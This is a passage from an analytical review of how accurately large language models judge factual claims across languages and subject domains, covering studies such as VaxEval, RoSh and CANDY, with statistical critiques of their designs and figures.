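The improvement on FactSpan is probably due more to the claims than to the models. Since the dataset is public, researchers could test this by calculating each model's accuracy separately for true and false claims, before and after the cut-off. If the share of false claims is responsible, most of the improvement should disappear within each group.

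## Tests on the same claims in several languages

When the claims are the same in every language, neither their difficulty nor the share that are false can explain why a model performs better in one language than in another. Researchers usually produce these claims by translating an English test set, so the comparison depends on the quality of the translation.

### What matching controls and what translation changes

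On a matched test, the claims that a model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, have no effect on the gap. Let b be the number of claims it judges correctly only in English, c the number it judges correctly only in the other language, and n the total:

$$\text{Language gap in accuracy} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Claims that are equally hard in both languages, such as one about an obscure export statistic, mostly cancel out.

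Testing a model on the same claims in several languages does not equalise how much text about each claim exists in each language. A performance gap between languages can therefore reflect any difference between them, including grammar and the amount of training text, as well as translation errors.

Translation errors can noticeably lower a model's measured accuracy. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined machine translations of well-known English benchmarks into other European languages. In a French item, "wrong" in the moral sense was translated as "faux", which means factually incorrect. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. Models solved both items in English but failed them in translation. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation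 error, after adjusting for flaws in the English original and for whether the model solved the English version. If one item in five had such an error, that alone would produce a gap of about 1.4 points between the English and translated scores.

Some translation errors are easy to find because they change a number. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares the numbers in nine translations of each test item. It reports four substantive disagreements, one of them in a Chinese item about vacant apartments. This check misses errors that leave the numbers intact, such as a translation that mentions "13 puppies" but drops the attribute that set them apart.

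Translation can also make a test question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes multiple-choice items in which the question and the answer options were translated separately. In a language with grammatical gender, the question's wording may then agree with only the correct option and give the answer away.

Such defects can account for nearly all of a measured gap between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected the translations in a widely used mathematics benchmark and standardised how they extracted answers from the models' replies, and most of the gap disappeared. Gaps are easier to close this way in mathematics, where the solution doesn't depend on facts that may be better documented in one language. But the result is a good reason to distrust small gaps on any translated test.

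Finally, translated test sets lack local content. A Chinese version of an English test set contains claims that circulated in English, and probably few of the rumours that Chinese users encounter. English may also have an advantage on such a test, because more has probably been written in English about claims that were first made in English.

### Vaccine questions in English, Spanish and Chinese

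The vaccine benchmark VaxEval contains both separately written and matched questions. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines: 1,340 in English, 250 in Spanish and 296 in Chinese. Only 7% of the questions are about misconceptions, and models did best on these, answering 93.0% correctly, compared with 82.5% on dosing and recommendations. In a sample of 150 errors by the best models, about half were answers too general to reflect the rules for a particular vaccine.

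Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. However, the questions differ between languages. All the Spanish and Chinese questions come from health authorities, but 422 of the English ones come from questionnaires in research papers, and the odds of a correct answer were about half as high for those. About a fifth of the Chinese questions are about COVID-19, compared with a ninth of the English ones.

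The regressions that should adjust for such differences are hard to interpret because the paper gives two results for the full set. In one, the odds of a correct answer in Chinese are 0.35 times those in English, which is a significant difference. In the other, they are 0.80 times those in English, which is not significant. Removing the English questionnaire items made the sources more comparable and gave a significant odds ratio of 0.62. The gap therefore narrowed if the first full-set result is right and widened if the second is. I would expect it to widen, since the removed items were the hard English ones.

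To isolate the effect of language, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024) on 100 questions, translated so that each had the same content in all three languages. The differences between languages were small and not significant. Outcomes varied by language for at most 7% of the questions, mainly those on safety and dosing. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the gap on the full benchmark comes from the questions rather than the language.

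That conclusion is plausible, but the two models they retested had little to lose. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 was already slightly better in Chinese than in English:

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro (2024) | 88.4% | 45.5% | 42.9 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 90.1% | 71.7% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.9% | 76.4% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.5% | 87.1% | 3.4 |
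| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 89.1% | 89.9% | −0.8 |
| All 13 models | 86.0% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| The ten models other than Gemini-1.5-Pro, Grok-3 and GPT-4 | 85.3% | 84.7% | 0.7 |

Three models account for more than 90% of the English–Chinese gap, and none of them was included in the matched test. All 13 models answered the same Chinese questions, so harder questions can't explain why Gemini-1.5-Pro did so much worse than the rest. Its score may partly reflect a technical failure, because Chen and colleagues counted empty outputs as wrong. Roughly 1,200 queries (1.64%) returned empty outputs. If a third of these were Gemini's replies to Chinese questions, that would be enough to explain its low score.

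The Spanish gap arose only because accuracy in Spanish dropped to 70.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, which the matched test didn't use. When the models answered directly, they were more accurate in Spanish (90.3%) than in English (85.0%).

The matched test is also small. With seven differing outcomes out of 100, McNemar's exact test reaches significance only if all seven favour the same language. A true gap of three points would usually go undetected.

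### Consumer health questions in English and Chinese

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger matched comparison in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*. They took 150 yes-or-no questions from a series of public evaluations of health search results. These were questions an ordinary person might ask, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. One bilingual clinical expert translated them into Chinese, a second translated them back into English without relying on the original, and a third settled disagreements. In May 2025 the researchers put each question to 11 chatbots through their public websites.

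The chatbots gave 1,572 correct answers out of 1,650 in English (95.27%) and 1,548 in Chinese (93.82%). The difference of 1.45 points was not statistically significant. For individual chatbots, the difference ranged from 4.7 points in favour of English (Grok 3) to 2.7 in favour of Chinese (DeepSeek R1), and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When prompted to answer as a committee of experts, the chatbots were 0.4 points more accurate in Chinese.

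These results make a large gap on simple health questions unlikely, at least for chatbots of that generation, but they don't show that accuracy is equal in the two languages. If we treat all the answers as independent, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about three points. Accuracy this high also leaves little room for a difference to appear. The gap looks larger when measured by errors, since 102 wrong answers in Chinese are 31% more than 78 in English.

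Six of the 11 chatbots, including GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek R1, had web search switched on, so their test was not closed-input. Their searches may have returned pages in the same language as the question, Chinese or English. The questions and answers had also been public for years, so they may have been in the chatbots' training data. Wu and colleagues point out that questions translated from English may differ from those that Chinese speakers would ask.

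### When every claim is true

The widest matched test by number of languages has a basic flaw in its design. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, collected 1,975 claims about the health effects of foods and nutrients that British or EU regulators have authorised. GPT-4o-mini translated them, which gave versions in 21 languages: the 20 most common on the web, plus Hindi. Seven models, among them GPT-4.1 (2025) and Llama-3-8B (2024), judged each claim three times in each language, and the majority counted as the verdict. (A separate experiment compares health topics in English.)

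| Language | Accuracy, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 97.3–98.2% |
| English | 96.2–97.3% |
| Korean | 91.2–92.9% |
| Persian | 87.8–89.8% |

Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar differs more from English. Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Turkish were among the lower-scoring languages.

The correct verdict was "supported" for every claim, so a program that always gave this verdict would score 100% in all 21 languages and outscore every model. The eight-point gap between English and Persian could mean that the models have less usable knowledge in Persian, but it could equally mean that they are more inclined to reject claims in that language. Portuguese may be ahead of English only because the models are more inclined to accept claims in Portuguese. Garg and Fetzer state that the task is only to recognise supported claims, but accuracy on such a task is weak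 evidence of how well a model can verify claims.

Translation errors can also distort scores on an all-true test. If a translator turns a true claim into a false one, a model that correctly rejects it loses a point. Garg and Fetzer translated the claims back into English and measured their similarity to the originals. The average was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. This rules out gross mistranslation, but a single wrong word can change a claim's meaning and still leave its similarity score high.

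How misleading can true claims be on their own? Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, tested both sides. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the two things it connects. Gemini-2.5-Flash turned these into sentences in eight languages, which do not include Chinese. The last two columns below are averages calculated from their results:

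| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), English | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 85% | 53% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 88% | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025), English | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 22% | 77% | 49% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything in Korean, including almost three quarters of the false statements, so Korean would be its best language of the eight if only true statements were tested. Qwen3-14B rejected most Korean statements, true or false, and a test with only false claims would make its Korean look better than its English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) has this second problem because it counts only refuted claims towards accuracy.

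In Park and colleagues' results, a test with only true claims would therefore get even the direction of Llama-3.1-8B's language gap wrong. Garg and Fetzer used other models and claims, so this doesn't show that their ranking is wrong, but their data can't rule that out.

### The RoSh study: the language gap in eight models

AUROC avoids this problem because a model's general tendency to say yes or no doesn't affect it. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Fair Fact-Checking* to compare eight models on 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They also proposed a fix for the gap, called RoSh, for "rotation" and "shift".

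The prompt asks in the language of the claim whether the statement is true or false. The researchers did not let the model write an answer. They compared the scores it assigned to "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word and used the difference as the claim's score. All results come from 750 claims that they had set aside. The Chinese column is included here because the average hides it:

| Model | English | Chinese | Average of the seven other languages | Language gap |
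|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B (2024) | 0.857 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 0.834 | 0.659 | 0.704 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-9B (2024) | 0.878 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-24B (2025) | 0.888 | 0.824 | 0.866 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-27B (2024) | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.833 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-32B (2024) | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.879 | 0.006 |
| Llama-70B (2024) | 0.879 | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-67B (2023) | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.014 |
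| Mean | 0.870 | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.046 |

Every model did better in English than on average in the other languages. The gap was widest for the two smallest models and close to zero for Qwen-32B. The worst result was Llama-3B's AUROC of 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing.

The English–Chinese gap averages 0.077, well above the overall mean. It is 0.059 even on Llama-70B, whose average gap across languages is only 0.014. A model with a small average gap can therefore still be clearly weaker in Chinese.

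The figure for DeepSeek-67B needs a correction. Its average of 0.861 matches the mean of six languages without Arabic, where the paper gives it only 0.642. With Arabic included, the average is 0.830 and the gap 0.045, which would raise the mean gap from 0.046 to 0.050. (The Arabic figure could itself be the error.)

The DeepSeek-67B results also show that a software fault can look like a language gap. The researchers first loaded a faulty tokeniser, the program that splits text into the units a model processes. It discarded all non-Latin characters, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. The AUROC in Chinese was 0.501 with the faulty tokeniser and 0.855 with a working one. If the researchers had not found the fault, it would have appeared as a language gap of 0.37.

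### Linear probes: what is represented and what is expressed

A model may give a wrong verdict in Arabic because it lacks the relevant information, or because the information is present but doesn't affect the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes with linear probes.

A model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers (3,072 in Llama-3B), and passes it to the next. The output head then turns the last activation into scores for possible next words. A linear probe is a simple classifier that bypasses this head. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results to predict whether the claim is true. The researchers fitted the weights on 750 labelled claims and tested the probe on the other 750. If the probe predicts well on those, the activations contain information that separates true claims from false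 ones, whatever verdict the model gives.

For Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's own verdict was close to guessing, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.871. Probes also beat the output head in English, however, so a good probe result in Arabic doesn't by itself reveal a problem specific to Arabic. The comparison has to be with English. Let H be the AUROC of the output head and P that of the probe:

$$H_{\text{English}}-H_{\text{other}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{English}}-P_{\text{other}})}_{\text{weaker representation}} + \underbrace{\big[(P_{\text{other}}-H_{\text{other}})-(P_{\text{English}}-H_{\text{English}})\big]}_{\text{failure to express}}$$

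On average, the output head scored 0.046 lower in the other languages than in English. The probe's mean score was 0.026 lower, at 0.910 compared with 0.935 in English. The other 0.021 of the gap is the difference between how far the output head fell short of the probe in the other languages (0.086) and in English (0.066). Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

The split differs greatly between models, as the paper's figures for each one show:

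| Model | Language gap | Weaker representation | Failure to express | Gap after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
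| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 | 0.003 |

Failure to express mainly affects the two smallest models. On Llama-70B, nearly all of the small gap comes from weaker representation. The negative value for DeepSeek-67B probably comes from the Arabic problem, because the probe average covers seven languages and the head average apparently covers only six, without Arabic. If both averages included Arabic, the value would be about −0.006.

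The word "express" calls for caution for two reasons. First, the answer words stay "TRUE" and "FALSE" in English when the rest of the prompt is in Arabic or Chinese, so part of the failure to express may come from having to switch languages to answer. A test with Arabic answer words could measure this effect. Second, a probe may pick up something that only correlates with truth, such as how often two place names appear together in text, so a good probe score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

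### How the repair works

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the activations for claims in other languages also contain information about truth, but in a different direction from the one the output head uses. To correct this, they move these activations to line up with the English ones. They illustrate the method with activations of three numbers and an output head that uses only the first as its score.

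| Claim | English activation | Arabic activation | After subtracting the Arabic average | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True claim 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False claim 1 | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False claim 2 | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

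In English, true claims score 2 and false ones −2, so the head separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Yet the second number is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones, which still separates them perfectly. A probe would find this difference, but the output head does not use the second number.

The repair first subtracts the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0). This centres the points but doesn't help yet, because the first numbers are now −1 and 1 for the true claims and again −1 and 1 for the false ones. A clockwise turn of 90 degrees then brings the second number into first place:

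$$(-1,\,2,\,0)\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} = (2,\,1,\,0)$$

The last step adds the English average, which is (0, 0, 0) here, so it changes nothing. All four Arabic claims now have the same activations as their English counterparts, and the head separates them again.

In a real model the right rotation isn't visible by eye, but there is a formula for it. Let A be the table of centred activations in the other language, with one row per claim, and B the same table for English. The rotation R is the one that brings A as close as possible to B:

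$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert AR - B \rVert_F$$

The condition under "min" allows R to turn or mirror the points but not to stretch or squash them. The solution comes from a standard decomposition of the matrix $A^\top B$:

$$A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = UV^\top$$

In the example, $A^\top B$ has −4 and 16 off the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives the 90-degree turn above.

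For each model and language, the researchers did the following:

1. They recorded the activations for 750 claims in English and in the other language.
2. At a range of layers, they calculated the rotation and shift and measured how much these improved the AUROC on part of the 750 claims.
3. They kept the best layer, then repeated the search with that correction in place, until they had up to three layers.
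4. They applied the corrections to the other 750 claims, only at the position where the answer begins.

The procedure does not change the model's weights. The rotation and shift don't require knowing which claims are true, but choosing the layers does.

### Results and controls

The mean gap between English and the other languages fell from 0.046 to 0.011. Averaged over the models, the repair closed 75% of the gap. This counts Qwen-32B and Llama-70B as 100% because they ended up doing slightly better in the other languages than in English. Including Arabic in DeepSeek-67B's average lowers that model's share from 80% to about 22%, and the overall figure to about 68%. Accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

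The weakest cases gained the most. Llama-3B in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and Mistral-7B in Portuguese from 0.646 to 0.896. The Chinese average rose only from 0.793 to 0.819, so the repair closed about a third of the gap between Chinese and English.

Almost any method can produce some gain if researchers try enough variants, so Ahmad and colleagues ran eleven controls. Eight of them changed one feature of the repair and measured the average AUROC outside English:

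| Intervention | AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| Full repair | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| None | 0.820 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| Correct rotation and shift at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Best-fitting map that may also stretch and squash | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Random rotation and random shift | 0.653 |
| Rotation fitted after pairing claims with the wrong English counterparts | 0.621 |

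Pairing claims with the wrong translations gave a much worse result than no repair, which is strong evidence that the gain depends on matching each claim with its own translation. The more flexible map also made results worse. With only 750 examples for thousands of dimensions, it fitted the training claims well but distorted new ones. The other three controls used only English. One of them fitted English to itself and left the score at 0.870, as expected.

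A rotation and a shift can be reversed exactly, so they neither add nor remove information. When they improve a verdict, the later layers and the output head must be making better use of information already in the activation. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone provide, because it comes from the model's own output. The controls do not show that the same corrections would work on a different kind of claim. The corrections also improved results on two other sets of multilingual facts, raising accuracy by 5.6 points on one, but neither set contains news.

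### Are these really fact-checking claims?

The abstract of *Fair Fact-Checking* describes the 1,500 claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but according to the appendix, they all come from BMLAMA-53, a multilingual set of short facts built from templates. Only 18 templates appear, and 1,098 of the claims come from the three on twinned cities, shared borders and official languages. One true claim is that Colorado shares a border with Wyoming, and a false one is that Croatia shares a border with Bulgaria. The paper states that the gap is equally wide for news and encyclopedic facts, but the promised separate results are missing.

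The study is therefore good evidence of a language gap in judging simple facts, but it provides little evidence about rumours. A false claim about a border is wrong in one checkable detail, whereas a political or health rumour may exaggerate something real, leave out context, or concern an event too recent for the training data. The repair was also easier than it would have been with varied claims, because the 750 claims used for fitting come from the same few templates as those used for testing.

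The translations are also imperfect. BMLAMA-53 inserts names into templates without adjusting their grammar, so some Polish claims have the wrong case ending. The English versions are mostly grammatical, so some of the measured gap may come from these errors. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, and the gap was already small on the larger ones, so the figure of 0.046 may not apply to current leading models.

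### English is not always the easiest language

A test that requires no factual knowledge suggests that English is not ahead because models understand it best. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 short scenarios in 12 languages. In one, the models read "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and had to answer whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the English items by hand, and 40 native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

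| Language | GPT-4o (2024) | Grok-3 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Italian | 89% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Chinese | 89% | 86% | 73% | 97% |
| English | 82% | 91% | 75% | 94% |
| Arabic | 77% | 79% | 74% | 95% |
| Japanese | 59% | 59% | 51% | 98% |

None of the models did best in English. It ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o scored seven points higher in Chinese than in English. Native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the adapted items were about equally hard for people in all of them. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into units may suit some languages better than others, but they did not test this.

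English can thus be the best language for judging facts without being the best for understanding a sentence. One explanation is that models have seen more text about the relevant facts in English, which would also fit the weaker representations that the RoSh probes found in other languages. But the two studies are only loosely comparable, because they share no models and the comprehension items all follow one narrow pattern, in which the main difficulty is working out who did what to whom. A stronger test would give the same models both kinds of item in the same languages. If a model understood the Chinese sentences as well as the English ones but still judged facts less accurately in Chinese, poor comprehension would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

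## Public health, society and politics compared

Comparing subjects raises the same problem as comparing languages, because each subject is tested on different claims. In FactSpan, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of health claims and 37% of claims about the economy and environment, but those claims came from 30 languages and many fact-checkers. CANDY allows a closer comparison because all its claims are in Chinese. Guo and colleagues also published the number of true and false claims in each domain, so we can check how much that mix affects the scores.

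### The claims and scores in CANDY

CANDY has 20,435 claims dated from March 2017 to October 2024, and 9,938 of them are false. The largest sources are the China Internet Joint Rumour Debunking Platform (2,172 claims) and the state news agency Xinhua (1,255). Some of the true claims come from a daily popular-science column on the debunking platform. Guo and colleagues removed rumours that were too subjective to verify. They also altered some claims, partly to balance the number of true and false ones. For instance, they changed a rule about contaminants in pickled vegetables to refer to another food. Some of the false claims may therefore never have circulated as rumours.

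The researchers sorted the claims into seven domains. They describe politics, culture, science and health as knowledge-intensive, because checking these claims requires expertise. Society and disasters are time-sensitive, and everyday life depends mostly on common sense. The table gives the average results with the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Its last two columns compare accuracy with that of a program that always picks the more common label.

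| Domain | Claims | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 | Always the commoner label | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6,789 | 79.01% | 77.90% | 58.0% (false) | 21.0 |
| Politics | 1,353 | 80.25% | 75.03% | 60.8% (true) | 19.5 |
| Society | 7,903 | 73.85% | 69.11% | 54.0% (true) | 19.8 |
| Culture | 1,569 | 82.77% | 60.03% | 79.4% (true) | 3.4 |
| Science | 879 | 76.21% | 75.01% | 57.8% (false) | 18.4 |
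| Disasters | 1,229 | 69.01% | 62.20% | 50.9% (true) | 18.2 |
| Everyday life | 713 | 70.47% | 65.79% | 56.0% (false) | 14.5 |

These scores cover the whole dataset, not just the claims from after each model's cut-off. The paper's separate results for older and newer claims confirm this. For all three Qwen-2.5 models (2024), the overall accuracy on politics equals the average of the two results, weighted 71% for older claims and 29% for newer ones. The paper lists scores for eleven models, but the averages are correct only if they also include a twelfth, Yi-large.

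### Is society really harder?

Accuracy is five to six points lower on society than on health and politics. Most of that gap disappears when we subtract the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. All three domains are then 19 to 21 points above this baseline, and culture drops from first place to last.

This correction is too crude, however, because it makes domains with uneven labels look worse than they should. A model that recognises 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones in every domain would be 80% accurate everywhere, but its accuracy would be 26 points above the share of the more common label in society and only 19 points above it in politics.

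A better comparison uses the recognition rates for true and false claims. We can estimate these from accuracy, F1 and the class totals, as in the worked example on culture. GPT-4o (2024) had an accuracy of 76.92% and an F1 of 78.21% on society, which means about 1,824 errors:

$$TP = \frac{F1 \times \text{errors}}{2\,(1-F1)} = \frac{0.7821 \times 1824}{2 \times 0.2179} \approx 3273$$

So GPT-4o caught about 3,273 of the 3,633 false claims and missed 360. The other 1,464 errors were true claims that it called false. The same calculation for other models and domains gives these approximate rates:

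| Model | Health: false, true | Politics: false, true | Society: false, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90%, 85% | 92%, 80% | 90%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 80%, 96% | 97%, 78% | 88%, 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (2024) | 72%, 95% | 82%, 93% | 72%, 87% |
| Baichuan4-Turbo (2024) | 45%, 97% | 65%, 89% | 44%, 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 20%, 100% | 23%, 100% | 14%, 98% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is about 79% for health, 80% for politics and 73% for society. These averages cover nine models and exclude DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-QwQ-Plus, whose published F1 on politics is slightly higher than the class totals allow. All nine models scored lowest on society among the three domains, so its deficit is not a result of the label shares. Culture, which had the highest raw accuracy, has a balanced accuracy of about 75%.

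The models make different kinds of errors on claims about society. GPT-4o detects nine in ten false claims in all three domains but rejects a third of the true claims about society, so its errors there are mostly false alarms. Baichuan4-Turbo rarely raises a false alarm but misses more than half of the rumours.

The last row of the table is further evidence against the statement in *CANDY* that small models label most claims as misinformation. If Qwen-2.5-7B had labeled every health claim false, its F1 on those claims would have been 73%, but it was 33%. The caption of the paper's chart of accuracy on true and false claims repeats that models tend to classify claims as misinformation, which contradicts the published F1 scores for the small models. Someone may have swapped the two labels when preparing the chart or its description.

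### Accuracy on claims from after the cut-off

Averaged over all models and prompts in CANDY, accuracy fell 6.9 points, from 77.3% on claims from before a model's knowledge cut-off to 70.4% on later ones, and F1 fell 7.5 points. Accuracy fell 12.8 points for GPT-3.5, which has the earliest cut-off (October 2021), but rose 1.4 points for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The results by domain need care because some published figures are inconsistent. GPT-4o's accuracy on society claims is listed as 67.24% both before and after the cut-off, but its overall accuracy on them is listed as 76.92%. Several overall scores for ChatGLM4 and Baichuan4-Turbo also fall outside the range between the scores before and after the cut-off. The figures for the three Qwen-2.5 models do not have these problems. These models also share a cut-off of October 2023, so all three had the same older and newer claims.

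The paper doesn't list how many older and newer claims are false, but the results of Qwen-2.5-7B give a good estimate. This model called nearly everything true, so almost all its errors are false claims that it missed. That gives

$$\text{Share of false claims} \approx (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \frac{2-F1}{2\,(1-F1)}$$

For the whole dataset, this formula gives 58% for health, 39% for politics and 47% for society. The true figures are 58%, 39% and 46%. Applying it to each period and combining the result with the scores of Qwen-2.5-72B gives the following estimates, which could be off by a couple of points:

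| Before and after October 2023 | Health | Politics | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims | 62%, 50% | 42%, 34% | 53%, 38% |
| False claims recognised by Qwen-2.5-72B | 75%, 64% | 87%, 65% | 75%, 61% |
| True claims recognised by Qwen-2.5-72B | 95%, 96% | 94%, 94% | 90%, 87% |
| Published accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.3%, 79.9% | 90.8%, 83.9% | 82.0%, 76.7% |

On newer claims, Qwen-2.5-72B was much worse at recognising false claims in all three domains, but hardly worse at recognising true ones. Its overall accuracy understates this decline because a larger share of the newer claims are true, and the model classifies true claims more accurately. The effect is clearer for Qwen-2.5-14B, whose accuracy on society claims rose slightly, from 76.7% to 77.1%, while the share of false claims it caught fell from about 63% to 56%.

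### Why CANDY and FactSpan disagree about newer claims

In FactSpan, most models were more accurate on claims from after the cut-off. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on newer ones, but *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) found no such fall for GPT-3.5.

One difference is that models could abstain in FactSpan but had to choose in CANDY. Abstaining on the hardest new claims would keep accuracy high, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the follow-up test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 766 of 1,970 claims about later events and abstained on 1,053. If it had tossed a coin for those, it would have been right on about 66% of all the claims. The same calculation for claims from before the cut-off, using its overall abstention rate, gives about 63%, so accuracy still doesn't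 fall after the cut-off.

The share of false claims probably matters more. It fell in CANDY's three main domains, but in FactSpan it probably rose when the source of the claims changed. GPT-4o recognises 90% of false claims about society and 66% of true ones, so a fall in the false share from 53% to 38% would by itself lower its accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a rise in the false share would increase it. The data in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* come from the same ClaimReview feed as FactSpan's later claims, which fits this explanation.

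The content of the claims also differs. Some new claims can be checked with older knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims published after the models' cut-offs and found some that rested on older facts, such as an American law of 1986 or the cancellation of a British fireworks display in 2022. A model can also reject some false claims about events it doesn't know about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used 800 AI-written false claims about eight such events and asked the model for the basis of its verdict, with options that included general knowledge and resemblance to a known conspiracy theory. For example, a model needs no news about the latest meeting of the World Economic Forum to reject the claim that the organisation implants microchips in people.

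A model has neither kind of help with a story like the killings in Jilin. Land disputes sometimes end in violence, so only the police or a local reporter could say whether this one did. CANDY's newer claims about society probably include more such stories than the international fact-checks in FactSpan, though nobody has counted them. The two datasets differ in how many of the new claims a model can judge without knowing about the event, but they don't contradict each other about what models know.

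### Proposed causes of the differences between domains

Guo and colleagues attribute the good results on politics and culture to the models' stored knowledge, and the weaker ones on society and disasters to fast-changing information. Health should benefit from stable knowledge. Schlicht, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic detection of health misinformation* that fact-checkers usually test health claims against the scientific literature, much of which predates the claim. The cut-off results support this. The balanced accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B fell by about 5 points between older and newer claims in health, compared with 9 in society and 11 in politics.

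But health misinformation can also be hard to detect. Schlicht and colleagues define it as claims that contradict current scientific knowledge, so the correct verdict can change with new evidence. Free-form answers also leave more room for error than a verdict of true or false. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports on a study that asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% in the more serious category. The researchers chose topics prone to misinformation, so this rate can't be generalized to all health questions.

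Fast-changing events only partly explain the lower performance on claims about society. Qwen-2.5-72B already did worse on society than on health or politics before the cut-off, and its performance afterwards fell more on politics than on society. Another likely cause is that many claims about society concern local incidents that few outlets reported. If so, a later cut-off would be of limited help, because the relevant facts would still be rare in the training data.

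Breaking news is difficult even for recent chatbots. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims shortly before publishing its own articles on them. Some models wrongly identified pictures and footage as coming from Iran or Israel.

Politics has a different difficulty, which is that people disagree about what a claim means and how misleading it is. The American fact-checker PolitiFact uses a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" for this reason. Saju and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT classified 72% of about 12,000 PolitiFact claims correctly when it only had to choose between true and false. On the six-point scale, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) cites macro-F1 scores of 0.09 to 0.48 for models such as Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.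 (Guessing evenly among six equally common labels would give about 0.17.)

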